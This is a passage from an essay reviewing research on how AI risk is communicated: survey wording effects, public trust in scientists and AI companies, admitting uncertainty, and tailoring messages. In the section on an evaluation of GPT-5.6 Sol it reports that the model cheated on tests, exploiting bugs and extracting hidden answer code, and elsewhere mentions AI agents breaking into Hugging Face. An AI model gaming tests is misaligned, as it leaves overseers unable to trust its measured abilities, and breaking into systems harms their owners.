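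Employees of AI companies can see systems that outsiders can't, so part of this gap may come from a difference in information after all. They also chose to work at those companies, often because they expected the technology to matter enormously, and their colleagues mostly share that expectation. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them debate why they disagreed. Their views were still far apart at the end of the project. The group was small, but its members had much longer to exchange arguments than Soares had with his audience.

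People can share a forecast and still want different policies, in which case a better forecast won't bring them to agree. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about when an AI system would first have experiences such as pain or pleasure. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly. Yet 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build a system with such experiences, compared with only 17% of the researchers. Immediate government regulation had the support of 66% of the public and 41% of the researchers.

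### Experts react to wording too

The wording of a question can change the answers in public polls, and people who know the subject seem to be affected too. AI Impacts, a Californian research group, has been surveying researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited nearly 20,000 people who had published in leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses.

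In the survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date was 2098.

These answers are hard to reconcile because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply in 2042, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do until 2098. The word "occupation" may bring to mind a particular nurse or judge and the reasons people might not want to replace her, while "task" suggests something closer to a benchmark. AI Impacts is not sure why the difference is so large, but thinks the definitions and wording may contribute to it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an even wider gap in the previous survey, in which 2,778 researchers gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for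 occupations.

A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people within 16 years, or that they don't expect full automation until almost the end of the century.

Wording affects estimates of extinction risk too, though less dramatically. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Describing how something might happen probably makes it easier to imagine, and people tend to judge what they can imagine as more likely. (Different researchers may have answered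 the two questions, so no individual need have contradicted himself.)

In the latest round, the median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure. The average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a modest share of respondents move from 5% to 10%. According to Portfolio, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance across the three versions of the question.

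Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He argued that many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted and so promoted the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics also stayed away, the results would overstate the field's concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, mentions a different bias: these surveys may attract people who are optimistic about how far AI can go. It also finds that different framings lead to substantially different results.

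A University College London survey asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and avoided Dietterich's objection by not suggesting any answers. It received 3,718 responses. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% mentioned existential risk, and another 4% mentioned aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 11%.

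The article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. The question asked for people's biggest worry, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about propaganda, which she sees every day. The 3% and AI Impacts' 10% can both be right, because the first measures what worries researchers most and the second measures how likely they think extinction is. Leaving out either figure would distort the picture of what researchers think.

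Some wording effects arise partly from how a survey limits its answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI with subjective experience was by a fixed date, and asked others to name the year by which its probability would reach a fixed level. Researchers given the date 2100 gave a median probability of 70%, while those given a probability of 90% also named a median year of 2100.

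This apparent framing effect of 20 percentage points may have arisen because people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". A researcher who thinks there is a 30% chance that no AI will ever feel anything can't truthfully name a year by which the probability reaches 90%, because she thinks it never will. She has to make one up, and many people may have picked 2100. When the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the typical forecasts, it found no significant difference between the two ways of asking (P = 0.88). Experts who seem to contradict themselves may therefore have been limited by the answers the survey allowed.

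### Emails to American legislators

Politicians have to make decisions about AI without being specialists or having much time to learn. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether legislators mostly want expert information on the subject. In late 2021, a think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators' offices about AI.

Each office got one of six emails at random. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only gave the organisation's background. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition with China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial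 recognition software.

Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two were about equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5 in 100 offices had responded to the control emails, about 6.4 would have responded to expert information and 6.7 to a story. In both parties, emphasizing ethics worked as well as emphasizing competition.

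Here "engagement" means clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "just as persuasive as expert information", but the experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed their mind or vote, and an assistant may have clicked instead. It shows that people opened and acted on emails with a story as often as emails with a fact sheet. Getting attention is still useful, because a legislator who never clicks the link can't learn anything from the page it leads to.

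Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a larger set of trials, on substance use, that found a possible advantage for stories. In five randomised trials, researchers emailed fact sheets to federal and state politicians, with or without a personal story. They had selected politicians who already championed the issue, whereas the AI emails went to every state legislator. Addiction may also suit personal stories better than AI does, since many people know someone it has affected.

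Legislators in states that had not passed a law on AI were more likely to engage with the emails. This resembles the Harvard result, in which newcomers' views changed most. These legislators may also have had more to learn, but those in states with AI laws may instead have had better sources of advice. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, so the politicians with the fewest resources, who arguably needed the information most, were the hardest to reach.

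The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a position on AI to defend. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines whether the parties' early agreement on AI is breaking down. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If AI becomes a partisan issue, Kahan's findings on climate change suggest that giving politicians more information could leave them further apart. A repeat of the email experiment would need to ask legislators what they believed and record how they later voted.

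## Whose statements about AI risk do people trust?

A legislator who reads an email about facial recognition usually can't check its claims about the technology, and neither can most voters, so they have to decide whether to believe the sender. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes a listener's trust from a speaker's trustworthiness. She thinks it is a mistake simply to want more trust, because people who trust a liar are worse off. They do well when they trust trustworthy speakers and distrust the rest. High public trust in AI companies would therefore be good only if the companies deserved it.

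Researchers often divide trust in a source into competence, honesty and good intent, much as the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman did in 1995. An AI company may have competent engineers who know its newest model better than anyone else, but it could still dishonestly hide a failed safety test. Or it could report the failure honestly and release the model anyway, because it cares more about profit than about the people at risk.

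### What the surveys ask

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Similar shares of Republicans, Democrats and independents (84% to 87%) rated AI at least somewhat risky for society. Trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind did differ by party, though the report gives no figures.

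It does give figures for a broader measure, which combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and belief that science and technology benefit society. Among people who scored high on this measure, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of low scorers. On a five-point scale, 37% of high scorers rated AI's benefits for society at one of the top two points, compared with 18% of low scorers. The gap was smaller for risks, which 48% of high scorers and 53% of low scorers rated that high. The measure was therefore linked more strongly to seeing benefits in AI than to seeing little risk. Part of the link with benefits is built in, because the measure includes the belief that technology is good for society.

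People may not extend their trust in scientists to those who build AI. The press release *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025) summarises survey research by Dror Walter and colleagues. Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they worried about unintended consequences. Their views of AI scientists were also less divided by party.

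Other polls compare particular sources. The Washington AI Network asked who should make decisions about AI (*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026), and Morning Consult asked who can use it responsibly (*AI Trust Report 2026*, 2026). Two more polls didn't mention AI in their questions. AP-NORC asked what makes information believable (*State of the facts 2026*, 2026), and Gallup (2026) measured confidence in institutions.

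| Poll | Question, in brief | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | How much do you trust each to make decisions about AI? ("a lot" or "some") | Independent scientists 54%, the general public 47%, state governments 41%, Congress 36% |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Can you trust each to use AI responsibly? (yes minus no, in points) | Schools and universities −3, AI companies −14, large tech companies −18, news organisations −22, federal government −28 |
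| AP-NORC, July and August 2026 | Are you likely to believe information that each has verified? ("extremely" or "very" likely) | Scientists 49%, federal agencies 19%, the media 17%, a business 13% |
| Gallup, June 2026 | How much confidence do you have in each? ("a great deal" or "quite a lot") | Higher education 38%, large tech companies 20%, newspapers 17%, television news 14%, Congress 9% |

People trust scientists and universities more than technology companies, politicians and journalists in every poll that includes them, but only about half of Americans trust even scientists to a reasonable degree. The order of the others depends on the question. AI companies ranked above the federal government and news organisations when people were asked about using AI responsibly, perhaps because they were thinking of competence. A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults asked instead about motives.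 Large majorities thought AI companies encouraged AI use to gain power and replace workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science or simplify everyday tasks.

The Washington AI Network summarises its results as "scientists are trusted. CEOs are not", but the comparison is less clear because its press release reports the two groups differently. For scientists, it counts everyone who answered "a lot" or "some". For the chief executives of AI companies, it gives only "a lot" (13%) and "not at all" (34%). The other 53% gave an answer in between or none, so the share who trust the executives "a lot" or "some" could be far above 13%. Sponsors of the network's gala include Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, so it had no obvious reason to make the executives look worse.

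The same poll asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. More people chose their member of Congress (34%) than the executive (26%), and 40% weren't sure. Among the 18% of respondents who used AI several times a day, 44% chose the executive and 34% their member of Congress. That group was only about 270 people, and the poll can't show whether using AI made them trust the companies or trusting the companies made them use AI. Still, a company announcement that reassures its heaviest users may worry people who use AI less.

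None of these published results covers campaign groups, although such groups write many of the warnings about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they would be very likely to believe information from a non-partisan source, compared with 12% for someone they agreed with politically. A group that openly campaigns for a particular law may find it hard to be seen as non-partisan.

### When an AI company says AI is dangerous

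People normally expect a company to praise its product, so when an AI company's chief executive warns that AI could kill people, a listener may conclude that he believes it. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that went against the original speaker's interests. In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about how much power prosecutors should have, attributed to either a prosecutor or a criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker prosecutors, but a great deal when he argued for stronger ones, which would have hurt him.

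The Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), part of the campaign group's ratings of AI companies, counts warnings in a company's favour. It credits Anthropic's leaders with speaking regularly about extreme risks, such as when Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons within two to three years.

Critics reply that a warning can serve a company's interests, because calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also implies that it is powerful. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, because criminals might misuse it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Fast Company. Altman had an interest of his own, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI soon released a security tool and restricted access to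 it as well, either because it shared Anthropic's worry or because it saw the same marketing benefit.

Others suspect different motives. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, who accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would hold back its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed their talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing". He meant that they were trying to calm a public backlash before the sale, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's accusation. A company could do both, but the same evidence rarely supports both claims.

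Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives the most elaborate version of the argument. He wrote it for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the present harms of automated systems. In 1953, American tobacco executives met at a New York hotel and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the evidence against cigarettes. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives achieve the same delay by the opposite method, exaggerating future dangers so that politicians neglect documented ones such as discrimination. His main evidence is the order of events. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' language about extinction in September 2023 and pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

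This doesn't show that the warnings caused the weaker law, or that the executives were insincere. Ordinary lobbying against the act could explain the same events. Marketing also doesn't explain some speakers' warnings well. Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google, and Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, when they gave their best-known warnings, so neither was helping his former employer sell anything, although both may have been mistaken.

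How much a listener should learn from a warning depends on how likely the company would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that the company would certainly say so if it were. If she thinks a company with a safe model would give the same warning half the time, because it attracts investors, the warning should raise her estimate only to about 18%:

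0.10 × 1 ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

If she thinks a company with a safe model would say such a thing only one time in twenty, her estimate should rise to about 69%. Believers and cynics can therefore reason correctly from the same statement and reach very different estimates.

By this reasoning, a warning deserves more weight when the company gives something up by making it. Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos from most customers, though it may have gained prestige. It gave up much less when it proposed in June 2026 to suspend frontier AI development worldwide, because the proposal applied only if no competitor took advantage of the pause. According to The Star, that condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet.

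### Do the warnings damage trust in AI?

Amodei has denied that executives' warnings made the public dislike AI. He blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Gioino (2026) disagrees in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. She writes that airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements because it reminded passengers of crashes. By the 1930s they already avoided pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance. In her view, Anthropic's talk of safety impresses engineers, investors and corporate customers, who take it as a sign of diligence, but leads everyone else to associate AI with disaster. One of Anthropic's television advertisements opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones.

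Neither of them has an experiment to support the claim. The jump in Pew's measure of concern between 2022 and 2023 fits both explanations and several others, since ChatGPT was released and company leaders signed the statement on extinction in that period. The comparison with airlines is also limited, because flying was becoming safer and airlines that dropped the subject weren't hiding a growing danger. An AI company that did the same might be trusted more than it deserves.

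Dial tests that Engagious ran in July and August 2026 come closer to showing how people react. Focus group members continually turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. In July, they heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a break-in most participants hadn't heard about. Catastrophe then seemed much more plausible to them.

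An event may be better evidence than an opinion, no matter whose opinion it is. But Engagious also made other changes to the script, including adding a passage that admitted how much the risk sounded like a Hollywood film. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and different statements by the same three executives might have done better.

### The same words from different people

To isolate the effect of the speaker, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only its source. James Druckman did this in experiments published in 2001, using sources that people either respected or didn't. An argument about welfare spending changed opinions when it was attributed to Colin Powell, the retired general, but not when it was attributed to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show.

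People also give weight to a speaker's authority when the message makes no sense. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues, in which 10,195 people in 24 countries rated the credibility of obscure statements that only sounded profound. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.34 when the speaker was a scientist and 3.69 when the speaker was a spiritual leader.

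Brodeur and colleagues tested messages about AI and energy use, which worked about equally well whether they cited a scientist or a news article. The good news raised expectations of AI's environmental effect by 20.4 points on a 200-point scale when the text cited a scientist and by 20.7 when it cited a news article. The bad news lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The source affected only one of the many outcomes measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that could easily be chance.

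These results are compatible with Druckman's. A scientist and a news article reporting on science are both fairly respectable sources, and the texts contained specific figures, so readers had less need to rely on the source. The gap might have been wider if one version had come from an AI company or a group campaigning against data centres. The experiment shows that a journalist can relay a scientist's finding about AI without weakening it much, but it doesn't show whether people believe the head of an AI company, such as Amodei.

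A stronger test of the self-interest argument would show readers both a warning and a reassurance, telling some that the messages came from an AI company and others that they came from a university. If readers treat company warnings as admissions, they should trust the company more, relative to the university, when it warns than when it reassures. If they treat everything a company says as marketing, they should trust it less than the university in both cases.

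Research on related subjects suggests that labels matter less than one might expect. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024), 2,049 people saw false news items, some with a warning label. The label lowered trust in the item whether the warning came from fact checkers, the social media platform, other users or an AI. The AI's label was modestly more effective than the others, and clearly so among people who had little trust in news organisations. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about policies such as geoengineering were equally persuasive with or without a label saying that an AI wrote them.

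### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers who admit they don't know how dangerous AI is may fear looking incompetent. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants, that tested whether people trust a source less for admitting uncertainty. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that it might be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website with its readers.

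People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all, perhaps because it suggests that somebody has measured the uncertainty, whereas a phrase like "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess how large the uncertainty is.

John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive message or a balanced one that set out benefits, harms and the quality of the evidence. Participants found the two equally trustworthy when the topic was Covid-19 vaccines, but found the balanced message more trustworthy when it was nuclear power. In both experiments, people who had started out neutral or opposed found the balanced message more trustworthy, and these are usually the people a speaker most needs to reach.

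The persuasive message on nuclear power won more votes for it, however, even though readers trusted that message less. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues found a similar split between persuasion and trust in experiments with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States, published in 2021. Openly describing a Covid-19 vaccine's drawbacks made fewer people willing to take it but raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. An organisation that measures only how many people sign a petition would miss any effect on its reputation.

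These findings only partly apply to a speaker who must say that experts disagree about the risk of extinction. The range around an unemployment figure comes from a known method, and the true figure probably lies inside it. If one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, the true risk may not lie between them, and some experts must be badly wrong. In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that ranges and similar technical uncertainty tended to have neutral or positive effects, while news of disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects.

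Leaving out the disagreement would make the speaker less trustworthy, even if it led people to trust her more. But "experts disagree" is vague. It could mean that one scientist in a hundred dissents or that the field is evenly split, and tobacco companies benefited from that vagueness. She might say instead that about half of the researchers in a large survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. She could add that these are judgements, since there are no past cases to count, so that the number doesn't sound like a measurement. None of the experiments above tested such a statement about AI, so the expectation that it would preserve trust rests on results for much narrower ranges on more familiar topics.

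### Is AI like genetically modified food and vaccines?

A commentary in IPS Journal uses the examples of genetically modified food and vaccines to warn AI companies that facts alone won't persuade people. It reports that 88% of surveyed American scientists considered modified food safe, compared with 37% of the public in 2014 and 27% in 2020. The share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The commentary attributes this decline mainly to falling trust in institutions, since most people can't judge a clinical trial.

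The figures for food are weaker evidence than they look, because a change in the question could explain the whole drop in the share of people who called modified food safe. Both figures come from the Pew Research Center, which in 2020 added the option of saying "I don't know enough", and about a third of people chose it. The share who called modified food unsafe also fell, from 57% to 38%.

Gallup's figures for vaccines fit the argument better. Nearly all of the fall since 2019 came from Republicans, who became much less trusting of public health officials during the pandemic. That is a more likely explanation than Republicans losing knowledge about vaccines that Democrats kept.

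Knowledge still matters to people's opinions of a technology. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew the least about science and genetics, although they thought they knew the most. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) found that students who spent five weeks learning how genetic modification works became more positive about it. Trust may also partly result from people's opinions. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005) concluded from a British survey that people who already accepted genetically modified food tended to trust its regulators because they accepted it.

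In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich had 91 people rate 25 hazards. When people knew little about a hazard, their trust in the authorities was closely related to how risky they thought it was, a link that disappeared when they knew a lot. The sample was small, but the idea makes sense for AI. In the Wisconsin survey, 53% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, so they can know that chatbots make mistakes without having to trust anyone. They have no such experience of a system escaping human control, so they have to rely on what others tell them.

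Officials and companies insisted that vaccines and genetically modified food were safe, so people who distrusted those institutions became more afraid. AI companies, by contrast, say that their technology is both useful and dangerous. Someone who distrusts them might dismiss the danger as hype, or conclude that the companies are reckless for knowingly building something dangerous. Restoring trust in AI companies could therefore make some people less worried about AI and others more worried.

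Many Americans seem to want someone other than AI companies to judge whether AI is safe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting such standards, according to The Straits Times. But two-thirds of the people CBS News polled in May doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. A safety certificate from an agency people distrust may not reassure them, even if the agency does its job well.

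## When does fitting a message to its audience become persuasion?

Tailoring means changing a message's content, examples or vocabulary to suit a particular audience, such as when explaining AI to a 12-year-old rather than an engineer. It includes both explaining the same facts differently and choosing facts for their effect, which deserve different judgements. A doctor does the first when she tells one patient that a drug "thins the blood" and tells another, a pharmacist, which clotting factor it blocks. She does the second if she mentions the risk of internal bleeding only to the patient who seems unlikely to refuse the drug.

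Every short or simple version leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't show that a message has become persuasion. It helps to imagine the two audiences later comparing what they were told. The first patient would find only that the pharmacist had heard more detail, but the patient who was never told about the bleeding would find that the doctor had withheld a fact that might have changed his decision.

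### Five rules for informing people

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Five rules for evidence communication*, a comment in the journal Nature, explain how to avoid choosing facts for their effect. The team studied risk communication at the University of Cambridge, and wanted messages that "do not lead people to a particular decision" but help them understand the evidence. Plus, a mathematics magazine, lists the rules:

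- Inform people, and don't try to persuade them.
- Cover all sides of the evidence, but avoid false balance.
- Admit what is uncertain.
- Tell people how good the evidence is.
- Inoculate people against false claims.

An example of false balance is giving one dissenting scientist as much space as the hundred who disagree. Stating the quality of the evidence means telling readers whether a claim about AI comes from a large experiment or from one researcher's guess. Inoculating people means warning them about a misleading claim before they encounter it. Blastland and colleagues also advise giving the positive and negative versions of a figure together, which prevents equivalence framing.

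According to The Publication Plan's *Key principles for better evidence communication* (2021), scientists were traditionally advised to "sell the science", which can get the main message across but may damage trust if it leaves out something important.

### The case for advocacy

Nobody can follow the first rule completely, because the writer of even a balanced leaflet on AI and jobs has chosen to write about jobs. Still, some choices mislead more than others. No photograph shows every side of a house, but an estate agent who crops out the motorway is hiding something buyers would want to know.

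The other reply is that some dangers are too urgent for neutrality. Someone who sees smoke in a theatre shouts at people to leave and doesn't discuss the quality of the evidence. In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told Discover magazine that scientists who want public support for reducing a danger feel pressure to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each of them had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both. Critics later left out that hope when they quoted him, which made him seem to recommend dishonesty.

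If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, a strictly neutral leaflet might help people make up their minds too late. But shouting a warning in a burning theatre is acceptable because everyone agrees about what fire does and where the exits are, whereas people disagree about whether advanced AI is that dangerous. If fear of a catastrophe justified exaggeration, someone who thinks that slowing AI down would cause deaths by delaying new medicines could claim the same right to exaggerate.

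People can also use "inform, not persuade" to accuse their opponents of propaganda, which is itself a way of persuading others not to listen to them. For example, Curry (2020), a climate scientist who often criticises mainstream views on global warming, welcomed the rules as an "antidote" to "propaganda" about the climate and Covid-19.

The first rule suits a teacher or a government scientist, whose audience expects information. A campaigner can reasonably ignore it if everyone can see she is campaigning. Her urgency is a reason to recommend a law, but not to hide uncertainty or weak evidence, so the other four rules still apply to her.

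### One test result for three readers

A result from June 2026 shows how hard the rules can be to follow. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length means the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it doesn't mean how long the model keeps running.

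The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task ruled out, and METR counts both as cheating. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its horizon below 20 hours, and 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above 20 hours. If the testers discard the four tasks it cheated on, the model has solved three out of six, which puts its horizon at 20 hours, but six tasks are very little evidence.

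| How METR scored cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

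A fair version for a teenager might be:

> Testers wanted to know how big a computer job an AI model called GPT-5.6 Sol can do, measured by how long the job would take a skilled person. But the model cheated on some of the jobs, for example by finding the hidden answers. If cheating counts as failing, the model gets jobs of about 11 hours right about half the time. If it counts as passing, that rises to jobs of more than 270 hours. The testers don't trust either number, just as you couldn't tell how good someone is at maths from a test where they copied some of the answers. From other evidence, the testers think this model is about as good as the best of the others, and not far ahead of them.

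An engineer can use more detail:

> METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depends on how it counts attempts in which it detected cheating. The estimate is 11.3 hours (95% CI 5–40) if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours (13–11,400) if they are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it has run on the same agent software, though prompts and task wording can affect the rate. Other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend suggest that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art.

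A legislator needs to know how far she can rely on such tests:

> METR, an outside group, tried to measure the longest software tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, judged by how long they would take a skilled person, but could not get a reliable answer. The model broke the rules of the test more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR's estimates ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted the rule-breaking. METR does not think the model is far ahead of its rivals or could fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment partly on data from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

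These versions differ in vocabulary and detail, but all three readers learn that the number depends on the scoring, that the testers don't trust it and that the model is probably not far ahead. They could read each other's versions without feeling misled. The engineer might still complain that only the legislator was told about OpenAI's approval, which would belong in all three versions if there were room for another sentence.

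Cutting each version down to one figure changes it completely, even though every sentence in the table below is true.

| Reader | Sentence with a single figure | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager | By one estimate, AI can do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks | There is no point in learning to program |
| Engineer | By METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 11.3 hours | Progress has stalled |
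| Legislator | METR's middle estimate was 71 hours | Experts have settled on a moderate figure |

The engineer's sentence is the hardest to fault, because it uses the standard method. But an engineer may know that an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored about the same, and would then draw a conclusion the data can't support. The legislator's figure is a less sensible compromise than it looks, because the upper end of its confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even METR's warning can mislead by itself, since a reader told only that no figure is robust may think the testers learned nothing about the model.

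A short message can still be fair. eWeek stated in its headline that the result depends on the scoring rules, and left the numbers for the article. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to weighing 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots, which ought to make a person doubt the scale. A child could understand the comparison, and it keeps the proportions, since 3,000 pounds is about 23 times 130 pounds and 270 hours is about 24 times 11.3 hours.

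### How much does tailoring gain?

Campaigners who tailor their arguments to different people may gain less than they expect. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested political ads in the United States. They measured how different kinds of people responded to each ad, then used the results to pick an ad for each new participant. When all the ads promoted the same policy, this strategy changed opinions at least 70% more, on average, than two simpler strategies. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and MIT News reports that matching ads to one attribute of a person worked as well as matching them to several.

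In a second experiment, the team used targeting to choose which policy each person saw an ad about, and the advantage was smaller. This design is closer to what a campaign does when it talks to one audience about jobs and another about extinction.

Language models make tailoring easy because they can write a new message for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments for 8,587 Americans on one of four political issues. For some participants, GPT-4 tailored the argument using between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 for a generic message, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval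 for the advantage of tailoring from about −3.6 to +0.9 points, so any benefit was probably small.

Messages that GPT-4 had fitted to the wrong person did worst, at 3.1 points, significantly below the generic ones. A campaigner who misjudges her audience may therefore do worse than if she had used a generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, which miss the differences between people of the same age and party. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they stress that their result doesn't show that tailoring never works, and that newer models or richer data might give it an advantage.

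Matching messages to personality has had more success, though the effects are small. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a consistent benefit across four studies and estimated that matching would persuade about 2,500 more people out of every 100,000 who saw an ad. However, the studies measured how persuasive people found the ads, and people can call an ad persuasive without changing their minds.

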